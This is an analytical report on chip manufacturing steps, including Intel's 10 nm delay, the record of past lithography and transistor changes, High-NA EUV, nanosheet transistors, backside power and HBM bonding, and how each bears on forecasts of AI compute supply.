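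- Neighbouring blocks of transistors shared one dummy gate as a boundary, where Intel had previously used two.

Combining the new techniques was risky because their yield losses multiply. If four techniques each ruin 10% of dies independently, 0.9⁴ = 66% survive, and if each ruins 20%, only 41% survive. The techniques also affect one another, since a small error in a fin's position can push a contact out of place, and engineers may not be able to tell which change ruined a die. Outsiders knew even less, and TOP500's *In Intel's Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* could only speculate about which new technique caused most of the trouble.

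In remarks that MacSurfer reproduces, Intel blamed its 10 nm delay on aiming for 2.7 times the density without EUV, which forced it to use quadruple patterning that was "both complex and time consuming". Its chief executive also blamed overly ambitious targets, according to the headline of a forum thread by bug, *Intel's CEO Blames 10 nm Delay on being "Too Aggressive"*. The dimensions only partly support his explanation. Cadence shows several wiring layers at close to half their previous size, compared with a usual factor of 0.7, but the spacing between fins shrank only from 42 to 34 nm, a factor of 0.8. The number of new techniques therefore seems at least as good an explanation as the amount of shrinking, though nobody outside Intel has the defect data to tell which mattered more.

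Intel had made its earlier changes more gradually. It introduced a new gate insulator and metal gates at 45 nm while still using dry lithography, then added immersion lithography at 32 nm and fins at 22 nm. Each generation had other changes too, but Intel could start each one from a process that already yielded well.

TOP500 points out that Intel's 14 nm chips had good yields and no direct rivals, so Intel had little reason to sell 10 nm chips until they offered more transistors per dollar. Complacency may therefore have added to the 10 nm delay.

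Intel's delay set the industry back less than it set back Intel. WikiChip Fuse describes other manufacturers' 7 nm processes as similar in density to Intel's 10 nm, and TSMC was due to start volume production of its version in 2018. Buyers could therefore get chips of about this density from another company within two years of Intel's original date. For a forecast of total AI compute, the date that matters is usually when the first manufacturer with enough capacity succeeds, but a forecast that depends on one company's chips has to use that company's record.

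### The other eight cases

X-ray lithography printed fine patterns with light from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. Semiconductor Engineering says it was too expensive and failed in the 1980s, although IBM was still running a synchrotron for it in the early 1990s. Electron-projection lithography, a candidate for the 65 nm generation, sent electrons through a mask. Electrons repel each other, so a beam strong enough to print at the required speed blurred the pattern too much. Optical lithography kept improving and took the place of both.

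In 2003, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors added nanoimprint lithography, which stamps circuit patterns onto wafers, as a candidate for the 32 nm generation, due in 2013. A particle caught between the stamp and the wafer can damage the stamp, which then repeats the defect on later chips. Semiconductor Engineering still listed the method as not ready in 2016, and Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for chip production in 2023.

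3D XPoint, the best known of the new memories that Veedrac reviewed, was much faster than flash. Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 and promised products for 2016, but Intel only began selling them in 2017. The manufacturing worked, but the products never sold in large enough numbers to bring the cost down, because flash was cheaper, ordinary memory was faster, and both kept improving. Micron left in 2021 and Intel gave up in 2022.

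The successful steps mostly solved problems that chipmakers could no longer avoid. Aluminium had begun to slow signals in thin wires. Copper conducts better, but it contaminates silicon, so factories had to line every wire with a barrier. IBM announced copper chips in 1997 and shipped them in 1998. High-k metal gates reduced leakage by replacing the gate's silicon dioxide insulation with a high-k material, which can be thicker and still control the transistor equally well. In 2003 Intel announced that it would use such gates in 2007, and it did.

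FinFETs wrap the gate around a raised fin of silicon, which gives the gate better control of the current. Gargini treats these changes as one overhaul of the transistor and dates the end of its first phase to 2011. In 2013, Samsung began volume production of 3D NAND, the stacked flash memory that replaced flat cells.

| Step | Date first planned | Outcome | Main reason | What it replaced, or what replaced it |
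|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray lithography | 1980s | Failed | Cost of the light source | Optical lithography continued |
| Electron-projection lithography | About 2007 | Failed | Too slow | Immersion lithography |
| 450 mm wafers | 2012 | Failed | Nobody would pay | 300 mm wafers continued |
| 3D XPoint | 2016 | On sale in 2017, ended in 2022 | Cost and weak demand | Flash and ordinary memory |
| Nanoimprint | About 2013 | Machine on sale in 2023 | Defects | Multiple patterning, then EUV |
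| Intel's 10 nm | Late 2016 | Volume in 2019 | Low yield | Intel's 14 nm, TSMC's 7 nm |
| Copper wiring | 1998 | 1998 | Aluminium too resistive | Replaced aluminium |
| High-k metal gates | 2007 | 2007 | Old gates leaked | Replaced silicon dioxide |
| FinFET | About 2007 (ITRS), 2011 (Intel) | 2011 | Flat transistors leaked | Replaced flat transistors |
| 3D NAND | No single date | 2013 | Flat cells hard to shrink further | Replaced flat cells |

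### How the selection rule changes the count

Whether a step counts as late can depend on which planned date is used. FinFETs were four years late by the 2001 roadmap but on time by Intel's plan for its 22 nm chips. Using the roadmap's date for FinFETs leaves only three in ten steps on time. Companies tend to announce a date once they have a working process, so their dates are easier to meet than those in a fifteen-year roadmap.

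The results also depend on the stage at which a case enters the list. The table below shows the same ten cases under three rules, using Intel's date for FinFETs.

| Rule for including a case | Cases | Arrived | Late | Failed | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in an industry or company plan | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Pilot line ran the whole process | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Chipmaker ordered production machines | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 57% |

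Every successful step needs a pilot line and an order for machines, so a stricter rule for including steps can remove only failures and late cases. The shares found under strict rules are right for a step that has reached the same stage today, but much too optimistic for one that exists only on a roadmap. Deciding what counts as a pilot line also takes judgement. IBM made test chips with X-ray lithography, and G450C had a clean room full of 450 mm machines. If both count, the share that arrived falls from 67% to 50%.

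Checking every new step in one old plan is fairer than picking famous successes or failures, although one plan is a tiny sample. CDRinfo's *TSMC To Delay Transition To 450-mm Wafers* describes TSMC's plans to use FinFETs at 16 nm, next-generation lithography below 10 nm, and 450 mm wafers. TSMC was also considering printing with many electron beams at 10 nm. The FinFETs arrived. TSMC's first 7 nm process still used immersion lithography, so next-generation lithography came later than planned. TSMC did not use 450 mm wafers or multi-beam printing in volume production.

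New lithography methods have an especially low success rate because they compete for the same role, which is not true of every fabrication step. X-ray, electron projection, 157 nm light, EUV, nanoimprint, multiple electron beams and self-assembling patterns were all candidates to replace conventional optical printing. Chipmakers needed only one or two of them, so most were bound to fail, and only EUV has become a mainstay of the most advanced logic factories. A forecast that depends on finding *some* way to print finer lines is therefore much more likely to hold than one that depends on a particular method.

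#### Forgotten cases

Successful steps are easy to find because they are in every advanced chip, but many failed steps are hard to find. In the comments under its EUV article, Semiconductor Engineering mentions that the industry once considered lithography with 126 nm light, which "never appeared either". Few lists of failed steps include it. Suppose that 10 steps succeeded and 20 failed, but a researcher can find records of only a quarter of the failures. The researcher would count 10 successes and 5 failures, and estimate a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 33%.

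Relying on well-known cases can also make delays look more common than they are. Writers return to EUV and Intel's 10 nm process because their delays were dramatic, while hundreds of small changes to materials and machines arrive with little coverage. Counting those changes would make the success rate far higher. But a forecast rarely depends on any one of them, so they should be left out when estimating how often the steps that matter to forecasts succeed.

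Ten cases are too few to estimate a precise success rate, even with a perfect selection rule. If they were a random sample of independent cases, four successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. Narrowing that to ten percentage points either way would take around 90 cases, but the chip industry attempts only a few steps of this size in a decade, and conditions change in the meantime. A forecaster therefore has good reason to reject both 5% and 95% as the chance of success for a typical roadmap entry, but little reason to prefer 40% to 55%.

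### Which signs of readiness were reliable?

A working pilot line is a useful sign, but how useful depends on what it has shown. Intel could make working 10 nm chips long before it could make them cheaply. G450C could test individual machines, but not whether factories would buy them. Measured yield on chips of the intended size is much stronger evidence than a patterned wafer or a working sample.

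Customer payments are not strong evidence that a planned fabrication step will reach production. In its 2012 agreement with ASML, Intel gave 450 mm wafers twice as much research money as EUV, spread over five years, and ordered machines for both, but only EUV reached production. ASML (2012) noted that the purchase orders were subject to agreed conditions of sale, and ASML (2013) warned investors that customers might delay or cancel orders if they could not upgrade their other equipment. Because an announced order may cost very little to cancel, forecasters should ask how much money a customer would lose by cancelling.

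A second supplier of the same machine gives a factory another option if the first fails, and ASML listed customers' wish for more than one lithography supplier among the factors it competed on. EUV succeeded without a second supplier. The problem for 450 mm wafers was that suppliers of many different machines all had to succeed. As McLellan explains, a factory cannot switch until every kind of machine exists in the new size, including etchers, furnaces, polishers and measuring tools. If ten kinds of machine each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be is about 35%.

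Any one supplier could therefore stop the project. LaPedus and colleagues report an early sign of this from KLA-Tencor, which makes inspection machines. The company had sold one model for both 300 mm and 450 mm wafers, but in mid-2014 it introduced the successor for 300 mm only. Decisions like this are good evidence because a supplier that expects customers has a strong reason to prepare for them.

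Fit with existing factories separates the ten cases by outcome better than the other signs do. Copper, high-k gates and FinFETs needed new materials and some new machines, but chipmakers could introduce them on 300 mm or smaller wafers and keep most of their other equipment. X-ray lithography needed a particle accelerator, and 450 mm wafers needed a completely new factory. Exceptions include Intel's 10 nm, which used familiar lithography machines but was late, and 3D NAND, which needed demanding new etching and deposition equipment but succeeded.

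How well the existing technology still works may matter as much as any of these signs. Chipmakers adopted high-k gates when the old insulator was leaking badly, and stacked flash cells when flat ones had become hard to shrink. They abandoned 450 mm wafers when the existing size still worked well ("300mm is doing just fine", as Semiconductor Engineering put it). In an interview reported by DV Hardware, Hutcheson similarly explained that denser chips had slowed the growth in demand for silicon area.

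The steps that failed tended to be ones that chipmakers could do without, so the record is less alarming for compute forecasts than the number of failures suggests. But the record also contains very few cases in which an indispensable step failed, so it provides little evidence about how likely such a failure is or how long it would stall progress.

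## How far along are the new lithography and transistor steps?

Intel already sells laptop processors that combine the three main new lithography and transistor steps: High-NA EUV lithography, gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery. These processors are limited evidence for AI chips, because AI chips use much larger dies and TSMC, which makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, is introducing the steps one at a time. TSMC began volume production with gate-all-around transistors in late 2025, planned to add backside power in late 2026, and does not intend to use High-NA EUV before 2030.

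### High-NA EUV and its smaller field

A High-NA machine uses the same 13.5 nm light as an ordinary EUV machine but has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. The formula for half-pitch (k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture) gives the gain. With a k1 of 0.32:

ordinary EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

High-NA EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.55 ≈ 8 nm

These figures match the single-exposure limits in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. Because features shrink in both directions, one exposure can fit (0.55 ÷ 0.33)² ≈ 2.8 times as many into the same area. Chips will not become 2.8 times as dense, though, because factories already use multiple patterning to get below 13 nm, and the most advanced logic chips of 2025 had a half-pitch of about 11 nm. At first, High-NA would mainly let a factory print such layers in one pass instead of two or three.

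The wider aperture also made the exposure field smaller. The mask in an EUV machine is a mirror, and with a wider cone of light the incoming and reflected beams would overlap. ASML avoided this with optics that shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, whereas ordinary EUV machines shrink it fourfold in both. A standard 6-inch mask therefore has room for only half the usual field. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, gives the dimensions:

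ordinary field: 26 mm × 33 mm = 858 mm²

High-NA field: 26 mm × 16.5 mm = 429 mm²

The H100's processor covers about 800 mm², so it fits into one ordinary exposure field but is nearly twice the size of a High-NA field. To print a chip that large with High-NA, a factory has to expose two halves and stitch them together, and every wire that crosses the seam has to line up. ASML (2026) says customers can use Intel's stitching process or plan the chip's layout around the current mask.

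Designers can also make smaller dies and join them in the package. Nvidia already joins two dies in Blackwell, but each is about as large as an ordinary field allows, so the same package would need four dies to fit High-NA's smaller field. Smaller dies would also yield better. At one defect per ten square centimetres, 65% of 429 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 42% of 858 mm² dies. So the smaller field is an inconvenience for AI chips but probably not a barrier, as long as packaging can handle the extra dies.

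### Intel's first High-NA products

ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (15 July 2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA EUV machines to make some of the Panther Lake laptop processors it sells. Intel prints certain layers of its 18A process on these machines and has qualified the same layers on ordinary EUV machines. Yields match on the two types of machine.

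High-NA EUV took about two years to get from the first commercial machine, which Intel and ASML finished integrating in 2024, to a product. Ordinary EUV took six years to get from ASML's first production system to the first phones with chips made using it. High-NA had an easier start because it uses the same kind of light source, which ASML had already spent more than a decade improving.

But the shipments are little evidence that High-NA can print the finer patterns it was bought for. Cutress points out that Intel designed 18A for ordinary EUV and multiple patterning, so the products would have shipped without High-NA. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* adds that the new machines seem to print the same circuits as the old ones, though Intel has not confirmed this. According to The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop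 processors*, Intel originally planned to introduce High-NA with its next process, 14A, towards the end of the decade. Using it early on 18A gives Intel practice at low risk, since any layer that goes wrong can move back to an ordinary machine. This early use does not test stitching on a die as large as an AI chip's, because laptop dies fit easily into High-NA's smaller field.

In September 2026, ASML and Intel announced that High-NA machines had processed more than one million wafers. *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* (Killian, 2026) describes this as the two companies' combined count. The total includes machine testing and research as well as production, and the companies did not say how many of the wafers became products. For comparison, a single EUV machine that prints 125 wafers an hour and runs 75% of the time makes about 820,000 exposures a year.

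They also said that alignment, throughput and availability were "meeting Intel Foundry's expectations", but gave no figures. As with ordinary EUV, a forecaster would learn more from a measured wafer rate than from another milestone.

### Why TSMC is waiting until 2030

A High-NA machine costs around $400 million, twice as much as a standard EUV machine, according to Cherney in *Intel turns next generation ASML tool help make its laptop chips*. Cutress cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, based on work at IBM, that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard EUV exposure. On that estimate, replacing two standard exposures with one High-NA exposure raises the cost of printing by 25%, while replacing three lowers it by 17%. SemiAnalysis expected High-NA to become cheaper for most layers around 2030. This outside model dates from 2025 and could be wrong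 in either direction. For example, the finest patterns need more light, which slows the machine down and raises the cost of each exposure.

TSMC seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In the first half of 2026 it still considered the machines too expensive, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months*. In September, ASML (2026) announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in high-volume manufacturing from 2030 and expects to print more layers with it over time. A month later, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said he did not think starting later than some competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage, according to *HIGH NA EUV設備 台積電2030年導入* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

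Ordinary EUV was delayed because chipmakers could not get a machine that was fast enough, whereas the High-NA machine works but TSMC, its largest potential customer, has a cheaper alternative. TSMC's adoption date is still the one that matters for forecasts of AI compute. Production that starts in 2030 would add few AI chips before 2031, so forecasts that end in 2030 hardly depend on High-NA. If High-NA were late, TSMC would continue with multiple patterning on ordinary EUV machines, at a cost that rises with each extra pass.

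High-NA may reach AI hardware earlier through memory than through logic chips. ASML (2026) says that Samsung plans to use it by 2028 in volume production of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked in HBM. DRAM dies are small enough not to need stitching. According to Cutress, the memory maker SK Hynix installed a commercial High-NA machine in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* reports that Samsung plans to use High-NA for its most advanced logic chips from 2030, the same year as TSMC.

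#### Larger masks

A larger mask would restore the full field. At eightfold reduction, a field 33 mm long needs a mask pattern 264 mm long, which fits on a 12-inch (305 mm) mask but not on a 6-inch (152 mm) one. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC started an initiative to set up a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and to have machines that use them in production by 2033. ASML expects the larger masks to raise output per machine and remove the need for stitching.

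The plan resembles the failed move to 450 mm wafers in that mask makers, materials companies, design-software companies and makers of handling equipment all have to change their products, and any one of them could delay the rest. Intel, Samsung and TSMC support the new masks, but they also agreed on 450 mm wafers in 2008. The new masks would need far less new equipment than a new wafer size, which improves their chances. But if stitching works well on 6-inch masks, suppliers will have less reason to pay for the change. A forecaster should treat 2033 as a target and assume that AI chips made with High-NA before then will use stitching or smaller dies.

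### Gate-all-around transistors

The gate of a FinFET covers only three sides of the fin, so some current can leak along the bottom. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, called nanosheets. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides and can switch the current off more completely.

To make the sheets, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer and etches them into narrow stacks. It then dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended by their ends, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal. The gaps are a few nanometres high, and the factory has to fill them evenly from the side in billions of transistors.

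Better control of the current lets designers lower the supply voltage without increasing leakage. A 15% cut in voltage reduces switching power by 28% at the same speed. TSMC claims a similar improvement for N2, its first process with these transistors. Compared with its earlier N3E, N2 is 10–15% faster at the same power or uses 25–30% less power at the same speed, and it fits over 15% more transistors into the same area, according to Chang in Focus Taiwan. These are TSMC's own figures, and they include the effects of other process changes besides the new transistor.

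For an AI chip, the power saving matters more than the gain in speed. A chip that uses 25–30% less power does 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per unit of energy. The gain per unit of silicon is smaller, because a die of the same size with 15% more transistors, each 10–15% faster, does 1.27 to 1.32 times as much work. If an N2 wafer cost a third more than an N3E wafer, buyers would get no more performance per dollar of silicon, even at equal yield. Gate-all-around transistors therefore matter most to forecasts in which electricity limits compute.

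#### Who ships them?

TSMC started volume production of N2, its 2 nm process, in the fourth quarter of 2025. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports the company's claim that yield is improving faster than it did at 3 nm. TSMC (2026) reported that 2 nm chips brought in only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for 3 nm, but expected a steep increase in the third. In October, TSMC's Wei described the yield as good and expected total 2 nm capacity in 2027 to be more than double that of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*.

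Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* explains that Intel's 18A process uses gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery. Hardwareluxx's *Intel blick in den Quartalszahlen positiv in die Zukunft* reports that better yields and shorter production times reduced Intel's cost per wafer in the third quarter of 2026. Intel's manufacturing business still lost $1.9 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion that quarter. The loss covers all of its processes, so it doesn't show whether 18A is profitable. Intel (2026) also lists $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions, which suggests that outside customers bought very little.

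Samsung also has a 2 nm process with gate-all-around transistors, but it has postponed its next generation, the 1.4 nm node, to 2029.

TSMC and Intel gave no percentages in their statements about yield. The press figures for TSMC's, Intel's and Samsung's 2 nm processes are outside estimates, and they mean little without a die size. If defects fall at random and 70% of 1 cm² dies have none, only 0.7⁸ ≈ 6% of 8 cm² dies will have none, though designers can make many of the others usable.

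Production dates can also depend on the kind of chip. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, had planned to start making standard and high-performance 2 nm chips at the same time. According to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Rapidus will now make standard chips for uses such as cars and robots in the second half of its 2027 financial year and postpone full production of AI chips to the 2028 financial year or later. AI customers had asked for more from the high-performance version, so Rapidus had to improve its design kit.

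According to the same report, TSMC had been producing 2 nm chips for Apple in stable volume since the summer of 2026. Gate-all-around transistors are therefore proven for phone and laptop chips. An N2 accelerator shipping in large numbers would be evidence that they are also ready for large AI dies, as would a published defect density low enough to make one affordable. If large dies on N2 are too expensive, designers can stay with TSMC's 3 nm FinFET processes, which have plenty of capacity by comparison, and accept higher power use.

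### Backside power delivery

On a conventional chip, power wires and signal wires share the space above the transistors. As wires get thinner, their resistance rises, so more voltage is lost before the current reaches the transistors.

Some round numbers show why this is a particular problem for AI chips. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws about 1,430 amperes. If its power wiring has a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, then

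voltage lost = 1,430 A × 0.00005 Ω ≈ 0.07 V

power lost = (1,430 A)² × 0.00005 Ω ≈ 100 W

The transistors receive 10% less voltage than the chip's supply provides, and the wiring turns 10% of the power into heat. Halving the wiring's resistance would halve both losses.

Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, where they can be much thicker. The factory first builds the transistors and signal wires as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, removes nearly all of the original silicon from the back, and builds the power wiring there. In A16, TSMC's first process of this kind, vertical contacts connect that wiring directly to each transistor, according to 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*.

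The signal wires also have more room on the front of the chip, so designers can pack transistors more closely. Compared with N2P, an improved version of N2, A16 is 8–10% faster at the same power or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed, and it fits 8–10% more transistors in the same area. *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) gives the same figures, but both accounts repeat Taiwanese press reports, so neither is an independent measurement. The comparison isolates the effect of backside power fairly well because A16 keeps N2P's gate density and changes the front of the chip as little as possible.

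Intel was the first to sell chips with backside power, using its 18A process. TSMC's date for A16 has held so far. TVBS had earlier reported a target of volume production in late 2026, and in August 李 and 황 both reported that TSMC had finished development and planned to start production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a 2026 target that had brought in no revenue. N2's revenue grew slowly at first, so even if A16 production started on time, it would probably have little effect on AI compute before the second half of 2027.

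Wei said in October that some AI accelerators might use backside power, while phone chips such as the iPhone's do not. Large AI dies may therefore be among the first products on A16, before TSMC has practiced for a year or two on small phone dies. TSMC will have had that practice with the transistors, because N2 uses very similar ones, but not with thinning the silicon and wiring the back. Removing most of the silicon also makes it harder for heat to spread sideways from the busiest parts of the chip. Laptop processors made on 18A provide only limited evidence about this heat problem, because they use a small fraction of an AI chip's power.

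A designer who cannot use A16 can use N2P, which has almost the same transistors but needs 18–25% more power for the same work. That would be a real loss in a data centre with a fixed power supply, but manufacturers could still make the chip.

### What TSMC's schedule adds up to

Analysts expect most flagship AI chips of 2027 and 2028 to be made with TSMC's N2, A16 and A14 processes, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積先進製程潛在對手 日晶片國家隊Rapidus出師不利*. In this table, the dates and gains for A14 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), and those for A12 come from Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*.

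| TSMC process | Volume production | New step | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Gate-all-around transistors | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N3E |
| A16 | Planned for late 2026 | Backside power | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P |
| A14 | Planned for late 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets | 14% faster or 23% less power than N2P |
| A12 | Planned for 2029 | Backside power added to A14 | 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P |
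| Not yet named | Planned for 2030 | High-NA EUV | Not announced |

TSMC makes one major change at a time, much as Intel did before its 10 nm process. A16 and A14 are also separate branches of its roadmap, so trouble with A16's backside power should not delay A14.

Some of the claimed gains come from chip design. TSMC also says that A14 is 50% more energy-efficient than N2P, although its claim of 23% less power implies a gain of only about 30%. The 50% figure compares A14 chips that use TSMC's latest scheme for mixing fast and low-power circuit blocks with N2P chips that use no such scheme. An earlier version of the scheme already makes N2P chips 12% more efficient. Compared with those chips, A14 is about 34% more efficient (1.50 ÷ 1.12 = 1.34), which is close to the 30% figure. A forecaster who attributes the whole 50% to fabrication and then adds a separate trend for better chip design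 would count part of the gain twice.

Together, these steps could deliver A12's 2.3-fold improvement over N3P. TSMC introduced N3P in 2024 and plans A12 for 2029, so the improvement is 1.18 times a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power available for training assumed 1.28 times a year, or 3.4 times over five years. Even if every process in the table arrives on time and performs as promised, chip architecture, memory and packaging would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.5. The gap may be larger, because TSMC's figure covers only logic circuits and already includes some design improvements.

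The schedule also depends on a single company. When Intel's 10 nm process was late, buyers could turn to TSMC. If TSMC were late with A14, its AI customers would have to look to Samsung, whose comparable process is not due until 2029, or to Intel, whose 14A is still in development. Neither could easily replace TSMC's volume, so those customers would mostly stay on TSMC's older N2 and A16 processes.

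### Stacked transistors and 2D materials

Every logic gate needs two types of transistor, which today sit side by side. A stacked transistor, or CFET (complementary field-effect transistor), puts one type on top of the other, which saves area without printing smaller features. The factory has to build and connect the upper transistor without damaging the lower one, and then get power and signals to both.

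Two-dimensional semiconductors, such as molybdenum disulphide, are only a few atoms thick and would replace the silicon in the transistor's channel. A gate can control such a thin channel even when the channel is very short, which would help with the problem that made the 2007 roadmap so wrong about gate length. Researchers have made working transistors from these materials, but factories would need to grow them almost without defects across a 300 mm wafer and attach metal contacts with low resistance.

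No company sells AI chips made with either technology. The processes TSMC has announced through 2029 all use nanosheets, and Tom's Hardware mentions CFETs only as a later reason for TSMC to print more layers with High-NA. Forecasts for 2030 therefore don't need to include either technology, but forecasts for 2040 or 2050 that assume past rates of improvement will continue probably depend on at least one of them or something equally new. In the meantime, chipmakers can keep refining nanosheets and put more silicon into each package, which adds computing power but does little to make each transistor cheaper.

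## How far along are the new memory and packaging steps?

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the supply of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 more than transistors did, even though factories were using proven steps for both. The main unproven step in this area is hybrid bonding for HBM. Samsung had promised it for HBM4, but it may not be ready even for HBM5. The delay seems to have had little effect on buyers so far, because memory makers have been able to keep using an older method.

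### Which components ran short?

Epoch AI estimated that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies.

The researchers started with estimated chip sales, added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding, and multiplied by the amount of each component in each type of chip. They then divided the results by estimates of world supply. To estimate the supply of logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by an estimated price per wafer. For HBM, they used Micron's market estimate of $35 billion. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so they used analysts' figures. To measure the uncertainty, they ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain input from a range. The version that Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes did this 10,000 times.

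The exact shares depend on these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used nearly all CoWoS packaging output in early 2025 and 80–85% after TSMC expanded, but only about 11% of advanced logic output. Their share of packaging was therefore at least seven times their share of logic.

AI companies would buy most of the HBM and CoWoS supply even if it were plentiful, because few other products need either, so their high share does not prove a shortage. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. The shares do show how production can grow. The four designers could have doubled their use of logic wafers by outbidding other customers for about 14% of the wafers those customers were using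 (12 ÷ 88), but to double their use of CoWoS they had to wait for TSMC to build new lines.

Packaging was the component in shortest supply from late 2024 to early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been since. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic may become scarcer too, because Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's busy 3 nm process.

Memory is also the largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%. If the errors in the component cost estimates all pushed memory's share in the same direction, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Under the central estimates, halving the yield of logic dies would double their cost and raise the total component cost by 13%. A 20% increase in the price of memory would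 raise the total by the same amount.

### How an HBM stack is built

An HBM maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each memory die and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data straight up and down the stack, over tens of micrometres instead of the millimetres in conventional memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung showcases chip 3D architecture strategy at SEMICON Taiwan* (2026). The maker then thins the dies and stacks them on a base die that communicates with the processor. Tiny solder balls called microbumps join the layers. SK Hynix places all the dies before melting the solder in one pass, then fills the gaps with a protective compound.

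Losses compound with every layer. If each join works 99% of the time, the share of good stacks is

12 layers: 0.99¹² ≈ 89%

16 layers: 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

To keep 89% of 16-layer stacks, the maker has to raise the success rate of each join to about 99.25%. Testing removes bad stacks before they reach TSMC, but packaging there causes more losses. A Blackwell package has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts attaches successfully 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes such losses in its cost estimates.

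Height is the other constraint. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, limits an HBM4 stack to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard logic wafer. A taller stack would stick out above the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate, as an SK Hynix engineer explained in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). With 16 layers, each die and the gap beneath it can take up at most 775 ÷ 16 ≈ 48 micrometres, before allowing for the base die. Dies that thin warp easily, and the narrow gaps are hard to fill. In August 2026 SK Hynix was mass-producing 12-layer HBM4, while customers were still testing the 16-layer version.

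HBM also takes about three times the wafer area of ordinary DDR5 memory for the same capacity, according to a Micron engineer in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). He adds that memory makes up around 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs. Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less memory for PCs and phones, but they give up about three gigabytes of that memory for each gigabyte of HBM.

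### Joining copper to copper

Hybrid bonding joins chips without solder bumps. A factory polishes two surfaces, each made of copper pads set in an insulator, and presses them together. The insulators stick on contact. Heating to 200–300°C then makes the copper pads expand until they meet and fuse. Without bumps, the stack is thinner and the connections can be closer together. Reducing their spacing from 10 to 6 micrometres fits (10 ÷ 6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many into the same area. Samsung also claims that heat escapes more easily because thermal resistance is over 20% lower than in stacks bonded with heat and pressure.

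Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) explains why hybrid bonding is hard. The polished surface can vary in height by only about 0.2 nanometres, and the pads have to sit a few nanometres below it. A single particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart over many pads. Solder tolerates small differences in height because it melts and fills them.

The quickest method bonds two whole wafers and cuts them up afterwards, but it can bond defective dies to good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and 12 wafers are stacked this way, about 28% of the stacks (0.9¹²) would work, even with perfect bonding. HBM makers therefore need to test the dies first and place the good ones individually, which is slower.

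Speed alone probably would not rule this out. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that 26 million high-end AI accelerators will ship in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If each had eight 12-layer stacks, manufacturers would have to place 2.5 billion dies. A machine that places 1,600 dies an hour and runs 75% of the time places 10.5 million a year, so the industry would need about 240 machines. SK Hynix reportedly paid around $15 million for its first production system. At that price, 240 machines would cost $3.6 billion, about a tenth of what the world spent on HBM in 2025. Poor yield would be a bigger problem, because it would waste memory every year.

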